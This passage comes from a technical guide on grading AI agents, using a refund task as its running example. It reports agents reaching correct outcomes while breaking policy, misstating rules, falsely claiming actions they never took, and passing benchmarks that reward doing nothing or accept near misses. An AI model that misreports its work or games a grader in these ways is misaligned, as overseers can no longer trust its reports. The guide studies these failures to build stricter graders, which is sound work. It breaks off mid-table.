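says that at every point ($G$), if a refund occurs, a confirmation eventually follows ($F$, which here is an operator and not the set of forbidden events). The method comes from DECLARE, a 2007 system for checking records of business processes. Some rules can be enforced during the run, because the program can block a refund that comes before the identity check. It can't tell that the confirmation is missing until the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks with prescribed procedures, and every model did worst on the rules about the overall sequence of calls.

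### Milestones and minefields

Apple's *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely copied way of grading the path an AI system takes without prescribing every step. Each task has *milestones*, events that must occur, and some tasks also have *minefields*, events that must not. Arrows between the milestones show which must come first. The arrows can't form a loop, so the milestones form a directed acyclic graph.

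In one task, a user wants to send a text message from a phone whose mobile service is off. The agent must switch the service on and look up the contact, in either order. It must then call the tool that sends the message, after which the message must appear in the database with the right number and roughly the right text. This graph has the same shape as the one for order 118, so it also allows 2 of the 24 possible sequences.

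The grader compares each milestone with a snapshot of the environment at every turn and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. Some comparisons are exact, as for the phone number, and others are loose, as for the wording of the message. The grader then looks for the best way to assign the $m$ milestones $v_1,\dots,v_m$ to turns, considering only assignments that respect the arrows:

$$\text{score}_{+}=\max_{f}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{sim}\big(v_i,f(v_i)\big)$$

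Here $f(v_i)$ is the turn assigned to milestone $v_i$. The grader computes a similar score for the minefields, and if that score is above zero, the whole submission gets zero. Extra steps, retries and detours do not lower the submission's score. Lu and colleagues track efficiency separately by counting turns.

Suppose order 118 had four milestones and no minefields. An agent that skipped the identity check but did everything else would score 0.75, the same problem that arises with partial credit. The evaluator could require a score of 1 to pass, or define a refund without an earlier identity check as a minefield.

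Milestones about the database need particular care, because a refund stays there after the agent makes it. If the milestone is "a refund exists", the grader could match it to a turn after a late identity check and miss that the agent made the refund too early. ToolSandbox addresses this by checking that a given table did not change between two milestones. For order 118, the refund table would have to stay the same from the start until the identity check succeeded.

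Scoring a task only on minefields rewards inaction. In tasks where Lu and colleagues deliberately withheld a necessary tool, the small model Mistral-7B scored 76.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although GPT-4o scored much higher overall (73.0 against 29.8). Mistral-7B often failed to recognise when to call a tool, so it rarely called a forbidden one, and Lu and colleagues call its result a side effect of this. The criteria should also require the agent to tell the user that it is holding back, as in other tasks where it should do so.

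The graphs took a lot of work to write. One expert wrote the 1,032 scenarios, another attempted them acting as the agent, and the team then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models. ToolSandbox also leaves out mandatory confirmation and authentication, so it has no direct equivalent of the identity check in order 118.

### Generating the graph automatically

In *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a language model writes the graphs. The model receives the instruction, the available tools and information about the starting state, but not the reference solution, and drafts about six graphs. A program discards drafts that name a nonexistent tool, contain a loop or pass the wrong type of value between steps. It then keeps the milestones and arrows that appear in more than half of the remaining drafts. Finally, it deletes redundant arrows. For example, if the rules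 come before the refund and the refund before the confirmation, no arrow is needed from the rules to the confirmation.

During grading, DynSTEER compares each completed action only with milestones whose predecessors the agent has already reached. For order 118, the only such milestones at first are the rules and the identity check. The refund is added once the agent has done both, so a premature refund can't count as progress.

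Shi and colleagues compared the generated graphs with the experts' graphs from ToolSandbox:

| | Share of generated items that the experts also had | Share of the experts' items that DynSTEER found |
|---|---|---|
| Tool steps | 84.0% | 81.9% |
| Minefields | 91.8% | 75.3% |

DynSTEER therefore misses about a quarter of the forbidden events, and an agent could cause one of these without penalty. The unmatched tool steps are also a concern, because if most drafts happen to take the same route, a majority vote can make that route a requirement. The grader would then penalise correct work that takes a different route.

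DynSTEER also scores the run in stages and stops it when it looks hopeless. On ToolSandbox, a measure of how well the scores separate four models was 0.0500 with this method and 0.0270 when the whole transcript was scored at once. The measure depends on the spread of the models' average scores, so a higher value doesn't show that the scores are more accurate. An unfair check that hurt some models more than others would also increase the spread. By replaying complete recordings, Shi and colleagues found that early stopping would have saved 17.74% of the agents' steps.

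### Listing every valid order

*C3-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Tencent, takes a stricter approach. People first determine which tool calls depend on which others. A program then lists every valid sequence, including those where the agent makes independent calls at the same time.

In one example, a user wants a slide deck about popular films. The agent has to create the presentation (call 0), fetch the film rankings (1), look up details of the films (2) and generate the slides (3). Call 2 needs the result of 1, and call 3 needs the results of 0 and 2. There are five valid paths, with simultaneous calls in brackets:

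- 0, 1, 2, 3
- 1, 0, 2, 3
- 1, 2, 0, 3
- (0 and 1), 2, 3
- 1, (0 and 2), 3

The grader arranges the paths in a decision tree and prunes it after each call. If the agent starts with call 1 alone, three paths remain. If it then makes call 0 alone, only the second path in the list is left, and the agent must finish with calls 2 and 3. A call that fits none of the remaining paths ends the attempt.

This method accepts the expected calls in any order but rejects any other call, so an agent that made a harmless extra lookup would fail, whereas ToolSandbox would ignore the lookup. Listing the paths suits tasks where the set of calls is fixed. For order 118 it would give three paths, since the agent could read the rules first, verify the customer first, or do both at the same time. It would reject an agent that first looked at the customer's older orders.

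The benchmark reports efficiency separately, as the share of tasks on which the agent takes a shortest path. This is useful because a grader that required a shortest path would have failed all of Claude 3.7's correct work. The model solved 39.1% of the multi-tool tasks and got furthest through the dependent ones on average, but its shortest-path rate was 0% because it did not make simultaneous calls.

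Dependencies between tools lowered accuracy by 28.7 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1 solved 58.6% of the tasks with independent calls but 20.2% of those that mixed dependent and simultaneous calls. These models are now old. Some of the drop may also come from the strict matching, because agents are more likely to make an unlisted call in a complicated task.

### The argument for grading the product

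Anthropic's advice to grade the product rather than the path rests on an argument with three steps:

1. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the evaluator did not anticipate.
2. A check for a specific sequence fails these approaches.
3. It is therefore often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took.

There is good evidence for the first premise, such as the nine correct credit-card submissions that a generated grader rejected because they used an unlisted lookup. The second premise is true of an exact sequence but not of a partial order, which accepts any approach that includes the mandatory steps and follows the ordering rules. The conclusion also assumes that the product shows whether the approach was valid. That is mostly true of a code patch but not of order 118, where the refund looks the same whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity.

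Anthropic's word "often" allows exceptions, and its own refund example includes one, a required call to verify identity. But the example lists the required calls without specifying their order, so a grader that followed it literally would pass an agent that paid the refund before verifying identity.

Mullen and Gunderman recommend a strict check for a particular step in simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks, where the model may take an unexpected but correct path, they suggest a looser judgement of whether the steps solved the problem successfully and safely. Complexity makes it harder to foresee every path, but it doesn't determine whether a step is mandatory. For example, even a complicated refund requires an identity check first.

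### Successes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), researchers at the travel-technology company Amadeus, make the opposing case in *Beyond Task Completion*. They argue that an agent can reach the correct final state while skipping an authorisation or misinforming the customer. A grader that checks only the final state gives this agent the same score as one that followed every rule. A company that handles payments and personal data would have to reject such work. Cao and colleagues conclude that a good outcome should not make up for a violation.

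Their framework measures task success, efficiency, the quality of the interaction and compliance with procedure. To find what they call "corrupt successes", they combine success with six conditions:

- The agent's actions follow the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are true.
- Its claims about its own actions match its tool calls.
- The data it reports match the tool results.
- It respects the user's stated wishes.
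- It answers the user's questions.

Each condition $I_j$ is 1 if the agent meets it and 0 if not. With $U=1$ for a task that the benchmark counts as a success, the stricter score is

$$U'=U\cdot I_1\cdot I_2\cdot I_3\cdot I_4\cdot I_5\cdot I_6$$

so a single violation reduces it to zero. Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, with four attempts at each task, and used GPT-5 to judge the six conditions.

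| | Retail: success rate | Retail: success without violations | Airline: success rate | Airline: success without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the ordinary success rate but lower on the stricter one. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

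Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline transcripts in which the judge had flagged a successful run. They confirmed 30 of the 32 flags for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral, so the judge raised few false alarms in that domain. These figures don't show how many violations the judge missed, because they did not read the unflagged runs in the same way.

Many of these violations are not missing or misplaced steps. In the GPT-5 sample, Cao and colleagues counted 13 errors in which the agent's actions or decisions violated policy, such as offering unauthorised compensation. In another 11, the agent misstated the policy, and most of the rest were unexecuted actions, unanswered questions or wrong data. If the product includes what the agent told the customer, a careful grader of the product would also catch some of these errors. The figures are therefore strong evidence against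 grading only the database, but weaker evidence for prescribing the agent's path.

A database check and a list of required steps can both miss a false statement by the agent. In one run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but still described her as a "Gold member" when it transferred her to a human colleague. The benchmark required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged, so the run got full marks. The colleague might well have granted compensation the customer wasn't entitled to. To catch this error, a grader has to compare what the agent wrote with what the tool returned.

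Another case supports Anthropic's side. A simulated customer wanted to cancel or change a ticket that allowed neither. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new booking, which the policy permits. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book. The run passed only because of this early ending. The benchmark required an unchanged database, so it would have failed the agent for completing a legitimate booking. A check of the final state can be as rigid as a check of the steps if it accepts only one outcome.

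Both sides therefore accept that some steps are mandatory and that graders should allow legitimate alternatives. They disagree more about how much a violation should lower the score. Anthropic recommends partial credit, while Cao and colleagues give zero for any violation, which they list as a limitation because it ignores severity.

The severity of a violation matters a great deal when some of the rules are minor. For example, the airline's policy in τ²-bench forbids the agent from messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time. The run with the duplicate bookings that Sharma and colleagues describe got full marks from the benchmark, but AgentPex found four violations of that rule and four lapses of style. It gave the agent 85 out of 100, whereas a strict gate covering the same rules would have given it zero. For order 118, it seems best to fail a submission only for violations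 that would make the shop reject the work, and to report minor lapses separately.

### Evidence that a step took place

A check on a path constraint is only as reliable as the evidence of whether the agent followed it. The agent writes part of the transcript, so it can say "I have verified your identity" without having done so. The software that runs the tools writes the record of calls and results, so that record is much harder to fake, provided the agent can't edit it.

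| Step | Easy to fake | Better evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | The agent says that it checked the policy | The tool returned the current rules before the refund | Whether the agent used them |
| Verify identity | The agent thanks the customer for verifying | The identity service reported success for the person who placed order 118 | Whether the service was right |
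| Confirm the refund | The agent says at the end that it informed the customer | The message to the customer comes after the refund and matches the refund record | Whether the customer read it |

The grader has to read the call's result as well as the record that it was made, because an agent can call the identity service, receive a failure and issue the refund anyway.

Elkoussy and Perez check the agent's statements against its tool results. They describe two runs in which an agent gives the same correct answer to a question about some code, once after searching and reading the files and once from memory. Their program extracts the names, file paths and numbers from the answer and requires each to appear in some tool result. The answer from memory fails because the agent retrieved nothing.

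This catches invented details but not every false claim. Suppose the agent looks up order 118, sees the price of $40, and writes "I have refunded $40" without issuing a refund. The number appears in a tool result, so the statement passes. The grader also has to check that the tool calls include a successful refund matching the claim. A program can do this for a fixed set of actions, but checking free text usually requires a language model or a person.

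The evaluator can also redesign the environment so that the step leaves a trace in the final state. The identity service could write a timestamped record to the database, or the refund tool could block payment until the service reports success. If the tool blocks payment this way, a completed refund proves that the check came first. But the evaluation no longer shows whether the agent would have skipped the check if it could, so the block belongs in the test only if the real shop has one.

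Locks can also change the agent's behaviour. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, five of the seven models followed the procedure better than they did unaided. When the system instead stopped the run after repeated violations, four of the seven had their worst results, because they had no chance to recover.

If the environment blocks forbidden calls, the evaluator must decide whether an attempt counts as a violation. *CCTU* rejects forbidden calls, explains the problem, and reports two scores: one forgives violations that the model later corrects, and the other counts any violation as failure. With extended reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34.2% of the tasks under the first score and GPT-5.2 solved 24.5%. Under the second, GPT-5.2 solved 18.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14.8%. For order 118, a blocked refund loses no money, but it shows that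 the agent tried to issue the refund before it knew who was asking.

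## Submissions built to fail

Whoever writes a grader for order 118 will naturally try it on the reference solution first. They also need to see it fail a submission, because a broken grader that passes everything would pass the reference solution too.

### Why a grader needs wrong work

The argument for testing a grader on deliberately wrong work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good grader passes correct submissions and fails wrong ones.
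2. A grader that passes everything handles every correct submission properly, so correct submissions can't show whether it would fail a wrong one.
3. A wrong submission can show this, but only if someone knows that it is wrong without relying on the grader.
4. The evaluator should therefore run the grader on submissions that are wrong for a reason established independently.

Ordinary attempts by agents don't satisfy the third premise. If an agent mishandles order 118 and the grader passes the attempt, the evaluator sees a pass and has no reason to look further. The evaluator creates a known-bad submission by removing the identity check from a correct transcript, and so knows exactly what is wrong with it.

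A grader that passes a known-bad submission is faulty. Failing every known-bad submission is weaker evidence that the grader works, because it might still pass a wrong submission that nobody tried. How much weaker depends on an assumption from software testing.

### Mutation testing

Programmers have the same problem with their tests, since a test suite that passes a correct program might pass a faulty one too. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, proposed planting small errors to find out. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The altered copies are called *mutants*. If a mutant passes all the tests, the programmer probably needs another test. To apply this to evaluations, replace the program with a correct submission and the tests with the grader. (Making the small changes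 to the grader instead, for example by deleting one of its checks, is a different test that a later section covers.)

*Lecture 2* of a software-engineering course uses the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns $a$ if $a<b$ and $b$ otherwise. The table shows what three mutants return for two inputs. The correct output for both is 1.

| Mutant | $a=1$, $b=2$ | $a=2$, $b=1$ |
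|---|---|---|
| Replace $a<b$ with $a>b$ | 2 (detected) | 2 (detected) |
| Always return $b$ | 2 (detected) | 1 (missed) |
| Replace $a<b$ with $a\le b$ | 1 (missed) | 1 (missed) |

A programmer who tested only the second input would miss the mutant that always returns $b$. No input can detect the last mutant, because it differs from the original only in which number it returns when the two are equal, and the result is then the same. Programmers call a mutant like this, which looks like an error but is a correct program, an *equivalent mutant*.

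Nobody can try every possible wrong program, so mutation testing relies on two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that people write programs that are correct or nearly correct. The *coupling effect* is that tests which find simple errors are "also effective in uncovering much more complex errors", as DeMillo and colleagues put it.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, posed the coupling effect as an open question. Let $P$ be the program, $\mu$ its mutants, $\Phi$ the larger set of programs that a competent programmer might have written instead, and $D$ the test inputs. The tests deal with a program $Q$ if it always behaves like $P$ or if some input exposes it:

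$$Q\equiv P\quad\text{or}\quad Q(x)\neq P(x)\text{ for some }x\in D$$

For a simple class of programs called decision tables, Budd and colleagues proved that tests that deal with every $Q$ in $\mu$ also deal with every $Q$ in $\Phi$. The proof holds under several conditions, including that each rule in the table leads to a different set of actions.

They also showed that the result can fail without that condition. Their example amounts to a program that reads four yes-or-no conditions and takes one action if exactly one of conditions 1 and 3 holds, and another action otherwise. Eight test inputs are enough to detect every mutant that makes one of the program's rules depend on an extra condition. But a second program, which uses conditions 2 and 4 instead, passes all eight tests and gives the wrong result on the other eight possible inputs.

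A grader can miss two errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent has to refund $40 on order 118 and $25 on order 97, and the grader checks only that refunds total $65. It will catch an error in either amount alone, but it will pass an agent that swaps the two amounts.

Evidence from real software suggests the coupling effect holds often but not always. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* describes experiments with 357 real faults from five open-source applications. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) breaks down the same 357 faults. For 262 of them (73%), tests that detect the associated mutants also detect the real fault. Another 32 would need stronger or new kinds of mutation to be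 linked to mutants in this way, and 63 (18%) had no such link. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* measured coupling on a scale based on how many tests fail and why. Only 9.92% of its 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to any of 144 real faults, although about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

The Shape of Code's *Mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021) argues that even if competent programmers write nearly correct programs, small mechanical changes don't necessarily resemble their mistakes. This objection is stronger for AI agents, whose failures may not be close to a correct solution in any useful sense. For example, an agent might announce a refund it never issued. Evaluators should therefore supplement small changes to a reference solution with other kinds of wrong submission, preferably modelled on failures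 that agents have produced.

### Six kinds of wrong submission

Yin and colleagues built 3,427 wrong submissions for the 222 tasks in VerifierBench, about 15 per task, and grouped them by how each was made. The table applies their categories to order 118 and puts false claims of success in a separate row. Each submission except the no-op is correct apart from the fault described.

| Kind | Number in VerifierBench | Example for order 118 | Checks that should fail it |
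|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done (a *no-op*) | 222 | The agent calls no tools and sends no message | Refund, rules, identity, confirmation |
| Part done | 999 | The agent issues the refund but never tells the customer | Confirmation |
| Near miss | 907 | The agent refunds $39 and says that the refund has gone through | Refund |
| Added side effect | 501 | The agent also changes the customer's address | Nothing else changed |
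| False claim of success | Some of 796 | The agent writes "I have refunded $40 to your card" without issuing a refund | Refund, confirmation |
| Rule broken | 2 | The agent verifies the customer's identity after the refund | Identity |

The no-op is the easiest to build and reveals the least about the grader. It fails four of the five checks, so a grader would still reject it if three of those four were broken. The $39 refund fails only one check, so the grader will pass it if that check is broken. The most informative known-bad submissions break exactly one requirement each, and a good set has at least one for every requirement.

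Only two submissions in VerifierBench break a path constraint (a rule about how to do the task), so it can't show much about whether graders enforce these constraints. Three of the five checks for order 118 concern the path, so an evaluator should write more submissions that break path constraints, such as a refund after a failed identity check, an identity check on the wrong person, and a confirmation sent before the refund.

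Some known-bad submissions should also attack the grader itself, because its verdicts mean little if a submission can manipulate them.

These examples suit tasks that leave behind a database, files or a transcript, while errors planted in prose need other methods.

### Deriving near misses from a reference solution

Writing 15 wrong submissions by hand for every task is slow. If the reference solution is a list of actions, a program can generate many of these submissions. Zhang and colleagues do this by removing one step or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. They also add something harmless, such as an extra lookup, to produce an acceptable alternative that the grader should pass.

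The reference solution for order 118 has four steps: read the rules, verify the customer, refund the money and confirm. This gives:

- four submissions with one step missing;
- several with one wrong argument, such as order 119, a refund of $39 or $41, or another card;
- three with two neighbouring steps swapped, a change that Zhang and colleagues don't list but that order 118 needs.

Two of the swaps break the policy, because one puts the refund before the identity check and the other puts the confirmation before the refund. The remaining swap is an acceptable alternative, because it only moves the identity check ahead of reading the rules.

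The program should run each altered list of actions in a fresh environment instead of editing the old transcript, because one change can have further effects. For example, if the shop's refund tool only works after a successful identity check, removing the check also prevents the refund. The evaluator might think this submission tests whether the grader detects the missing identity check, when the grader could reject it for the missing refund alone.

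Some benchmarks supply the reference solution as a script that produces a set of files. For these benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues make submissions by cutting the script short or damaging one of its output files. They multiply a number by 1.1, delete a record, cut off the last tenth of a file, change a comparison such as "at least" to "more than", or empty the file. A program can make these changes without reading the benchmark's tests, which keeps the submissions independent of the grader. However, they note that such generic damage tests a grader less sharply than submissions written after reading the grader's code. To write those, they find each boundary in the code and write one submission on each side of it.

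Mechanical errors may be more realistic than handmade ones. Andrews (2005) found that generated mutants resembled real faults in programs, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If this also applies to submissions, a grader that misses several handmade errors may do better on the mistakes that agents usually make. Handmade errors are still useful for finding faults in the grader, but they shouldn't be used to estimate its error rate in ordinary use.

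### Labelling submissions before the grader runs

Yin and colleagues label each submission as correct or wrong before any grader sees it, based on the task's requirements and the change they made to the solution. Labels taken from the grader would have matched its verdicts perfectly, even if it passed every submission.

Labelling in advance also makes errors harder to excuse. Suppose the grader allows a 5% tolerance and passes a refund of $42. An evaluator who sees the pass first may decide that $42 is close enough, but one who has already written "wrong, because the order cost $40" has to explain why the grader disagreed. The grader may be faulty, the alteration may not have had the intended effect, or the test environment may have broken.

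Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, because of faults they found when comparing their labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own graders. In 35 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, which checks whether a web page is safe, the grader passed the page if there was no browser warning, even when the browser had failed to start. In three SWE-bench tasks, the grader misread parts of the test log and gave full marks when it found no tests to count, so a no-op could pass.

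In all these cases the grader treated missing evidence as success. A grader for order 118 would have the same fault if it searched the refund records for errors and passed any submission that had no records. Running a no-op submission would reveal this fault immediately.

### Full marks for doing nothing

A submission that does nothing can be written without a reference solution, so anyone can try one on a published benchmark. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten benchmarks and ran experiments on the suspected faults. They found problems with outcome validity in seven of the benchmarks and with task validity in seven.

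τ-bench had the simplest fault, which is that an idle agent passes on every request that it should refuse. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, points out that the idle agent's 38% beat o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 35%.

The table shows other overestimates that Zhu and colleagues measured. Of these faults, a no-op would have revealed only WebArena's acceptance of empty replies.

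| Benchmark | What the grader accepted | Overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Programs that fail on data of other shapes or memory layouts | 31 |
| WebArena | Empty replies, and correct answers padded with irrelevant text | 1.4 to 5.2 |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks that had not taken place | 33 |

KernelBench tasks require fast programs that run on graphics processors. The grader compares each program's output with that of a reference program on random numbers, but the output of some functions barely depends on those numbers. For example, one function subtracts 2 from its input and replaces negative results with zero. If all the random inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a program that ignores its input and returns zeros will pass. The grader also never varies the shape of the data or its layout in memory.

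To measure how much scores were inflated, Zhu and colleagues gave o3-mini three generated programs for each task in the benchmark's first level. The model looked for possible flaws and wrote extra tests, which the researchers checked by hand. When they ran the new tests on programs from an earlier study, the share judged correct fell by 31 percentage points. This is better evidence of an inflated score than the 38% for τ-bench, because it corrects the scores of programs that an AI system had actually written. The 38% is only what an idle agent would score, and a capable agent might solve many of the same tasks correctly.

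CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. One check looked for a particular command in the database's log, although the log didn't show whether the database had executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. Another check passed agents that contacted a certain server, but they could reach it without attacking the website. The team became suspicious because agents kept passing this check. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10 points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the overall correction of 33 points.

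Under the checklist, benchmark developers should also publish the score of an agent that does nothing. This takes little work and would have exposed τ-bench's fault before release. But a score of zero shows only that the graders give no credit for inaction.

### Near misses that published graders accept

Zhang and colleagues took the official solutions to 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench and derived near misses and harmless variations from them. They then ran the benchmark's own graders on these altered solutions.

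| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grader passes the reference solution and its harmless variations, and rejects the no-op and every near miss | 89 |
| The grader rejects the no-op but passes at least one near miss | 33 |
| The no-op passes the comparison of databases | 24 |

In the 24 tasks at the bottom, all from the airline section, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so comparing database states can't distinguish that solution from doing nothing. In 23 of these tasks, the grader checks nothing else and gives full marks to a submission that does nothing. The fault that Zhu and colleagues reported in τ-bench therefore remains in its successor.

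An evaluator who tested only with no-ops would have approved 123 of the 146 graders, including the 33 in the middle group, which catch on average only 53% of their tasks' near misses. If an agent on one of these tasks skips a required step or gets a value slightly wrong, it has nearly an even chance of passing. How much this inflates real scores depends on how often agents make such mistakes, which the audit did not measure. No grader rejected a harmless variation, so all the errors the audit found were false acceptances.

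Better graders also missed errors. Zhang and colleagues consider the graders of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the strongest they examined, because people wrote them by hand to accept any implementation with the right behaviour. The team removed one *hunk* (a block of neighbouring changes) at a time from each official patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks.

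For Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate grading program for each task, they used AI agents to search for faults. One agent read about 43,000 lines of grading code for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected faults. A second agent tried to refute each report and rejected any that it doubted, which left 158. The team could turn 70 of these into submissions and run them:

- 36 confirmed the fault;
- 2 refuted it;
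- 31 were inconclusive, because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks in the team's environment;
- 1 failed to run.

The confirmed faults affect 27 of the 82 tasks. Including the reports that withstood attempts to refute them but were not run would raise this to 62. The true number may well be higher than 27, because 36 of the 38 conclusive runs confirmed the fault. However, the reports the team could test may not be typical.

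Submissions built to fail are useful even when evaluators read a grader's code carefully, because a wrong verdict is much harder to dismiss than a fault reported from reading. Reading found real faults, but the second agent rejected most of the first agent's reports. The first agent rarely invented code. Instead, 83% of the rejected reports described intended behaviour or exaggerated how serious a fault was.

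One of the faulty graders checks a data-processing task by comparing five totals. It gives full marks even if every transaction belongs to an "unknown customer". A grader for a survival analysis searches the script for five text patterns and passes a solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers. Other graders are too strict, such as one that gives zero to standard commands for SLURM, a system for scheduling computing jobs. The grader was described as too lenient in 91 of the 158 surviving reports and as too strict in 29.

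Graders written by AI tend to have the opposite problem and reject correct work. Testing a grader on wrong submissions can't show that it is too strict, which may explain a result from the development of Veritas. Zhang and colleagues tried having the AI-written graders tested on artificial wrong submissions, but agreement with the official verdicts didn't improve enough for them to keep the change.

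### Changes that turn out to be harmless

An altered submission is not always wrong. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 submissions that Zhang and colleagues had cut short or damaged. Most of the 44 were still correct, so this 33% acceptance rate is not a false acceptance rate. The same thing happened on TB-Science.

| | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Altered submissions | 133 | 146 |
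| Rejected by the official tests | 89 | 100 |
| Accepted and still correct | 34 | 41 |
| Accepted but wrong | 10 | 5 |

If all the rejected submissions were wrong, the tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong submissions on Terminal-Bench (10%) and 5 of 105 on TB-Science (5%).

Many of the changes had no effect. In 15 of the Terminal-Bench cases and 18 of the TB-Science cases, the team had removed only something like a line that prints a message. Other changes affected the solution but left it correct. In the task about locating damage on a plate, one altered solution tests whether a slope is below zero instead of at or below zero, and it still finds the damage accurately enough. Software testing has the same difficulty with equivalent mutants, which are altered programs that always behave like the original. Budd and colleagues point out that for most interesting programming languages, no algorithm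 can determine in every case whether two programs always behave alike.

Removing a larger part of a correct patch makes it more likely that the result is actually wrong. When Zhang and colleagues removed single lines from DeepSWE's patches, an altered patch received full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of them the missing line was a comment or documentation. They therefore reported only the 36 tasks where the missing part was a whole hunk. They treat such a patch as incomplete by construction, but a hunk can also consist of comments or tidying, so some of the 36 may be false alarms.

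Someone therefore has to examine each disagreement between a label and a verdict. If the evaluator assumed that all 44 accepted submissions on Terminal-Bench were wrong and tightened the tests to reject them, the tests would reject 34 correct submissions. If the evaluator discarded all 44 as unreliable, the evaluator would miss 10 genuine faults. Zhang and colleagues settle every case by hand.

Suppose the reference solution for order 118 looks up the order again after the refund, and a program removes that step and labels the result wrong. If the grader passes this submission, a reviewer should ask which sentence of the request or the policy it violates. It violates none, so the reviewer changes the label to correct and keeps the submission to test whether the grader is too strict. If the program had removed the identity check instead, the submission would violate the policy, and a grader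 that passed it would need fixing.

Reviewing only the disagreements between label and verdict misses cases where both are wrong. If a harmless change is labeled "wrong" and an overly strict grader rejects it, the label and the verdict agree, so nobody reviews the submission. Some of the 89 submissions that Terminal-Bench's tests rejected could be of this kind. Evaluators can check by also reviewing a random sample of the rejected submissions, without telling the reviewer how the grader judged them.

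## Testing language-model graders with planted errors

A program can check most of the refund in order 118, but the agent's closing message can take any form, so evaluators often have a language model grade it. They usually test such a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of ordinary messages. High agreement is good evidence that the grader handles common faults, but the grader may still fail completely on rare ones.

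### How agreement hides a blind spot

Suppose two managers at the shop grade 200 closing messages. They fail 40 because the agent never says that the refund went through, and another 4 because the agent names the wrong destination for the money. The grader catches the first 40 but misses the other 4. Its agreement with the managers is still high, at 98% of messages and a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, even though it never checks where the money went.

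Four errors are also too few to estimate a grader's miss rate. A grader that caught all four might still miss half of all such errors (the 95% upper limit is 53%). To bring that limit below 5%, it would have to catch about 60 in a row, and the managers would have to read about 3,000 ordinary messages to find 60 errors. Changing the destination in 60 correct messages is much quicker.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests language-model graders by editing their inputs. In one experiment, three models judged solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and their verdicts matched the known labels 90% to 98% of the time. When another model planted flaws in correct solutions, the same graders caught only 9% to 68% of them. The lowest figures came from Gemma 3 4B, a very small model. Some of the flaws may also have been too mild to justify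 a fail, since the tool's catalogue includes broken formatting and unsupported claims as well as errors of reasoning.

### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* consists of an answer and a copy with one planted error. It applies the idea of a known-bad submission to prose. The grader judges both versions separately, with the same instructions, criteria and evidence. With a pass-or-fail grader there are four possible results:

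| Original | Copy with the error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The grader caught the error |
| Pass | Pass | The grader missed the error |
| Fail | Fail | The pair shows nothing about the error, because the grader had already rejected the original |
| Fail | Pass | The verdict moved the wrong way, perhaps by chance |

If the grader gives scores instead, the evaluator can count how often the original scores higher. With $w$ as that share and $t$ as the share of ties, a common summary is

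$$\text{paired AUROC}=w+\tfrac{1}{2}t$$

which is 1 if the original always scores higher and 0.5 if the grader can't tell the two apart.

Good and bad answers written separately don't isolate the error, because they can differ in other ways. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, found this problem in MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each come with a correct and a false answer. Many of the correct answers cited the results of a study, while more than 85% of the false ones cited nothing. A grader could have preferred the correct answers just because they mentioned evidence, so Farrow and colleagues discarded 510 of the 1,000 pairs.

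Before language-model graders existed, researchers in machine translation built "challenge sets" with planted errors to test the metrics that score translations. A typical item pairs a good translation with one that contains a specific error, such as a wrong number or a missing "not", and the metric should score the good one higher. FBI, a 2024 benchmark that Farrow and colleagues cite, planted flaws in good answers and found that language-model graders missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

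### Edits that should change the verdict, and edits that should not

A planted error should change the grader's verdict, but a change in wording, layout or length usually should not. Here is one pair of each kind for order 118. In both pairs, the database shows a $40 refund to the original card.

| Pair | Original message (pass) | Edited message | Correct verdict on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
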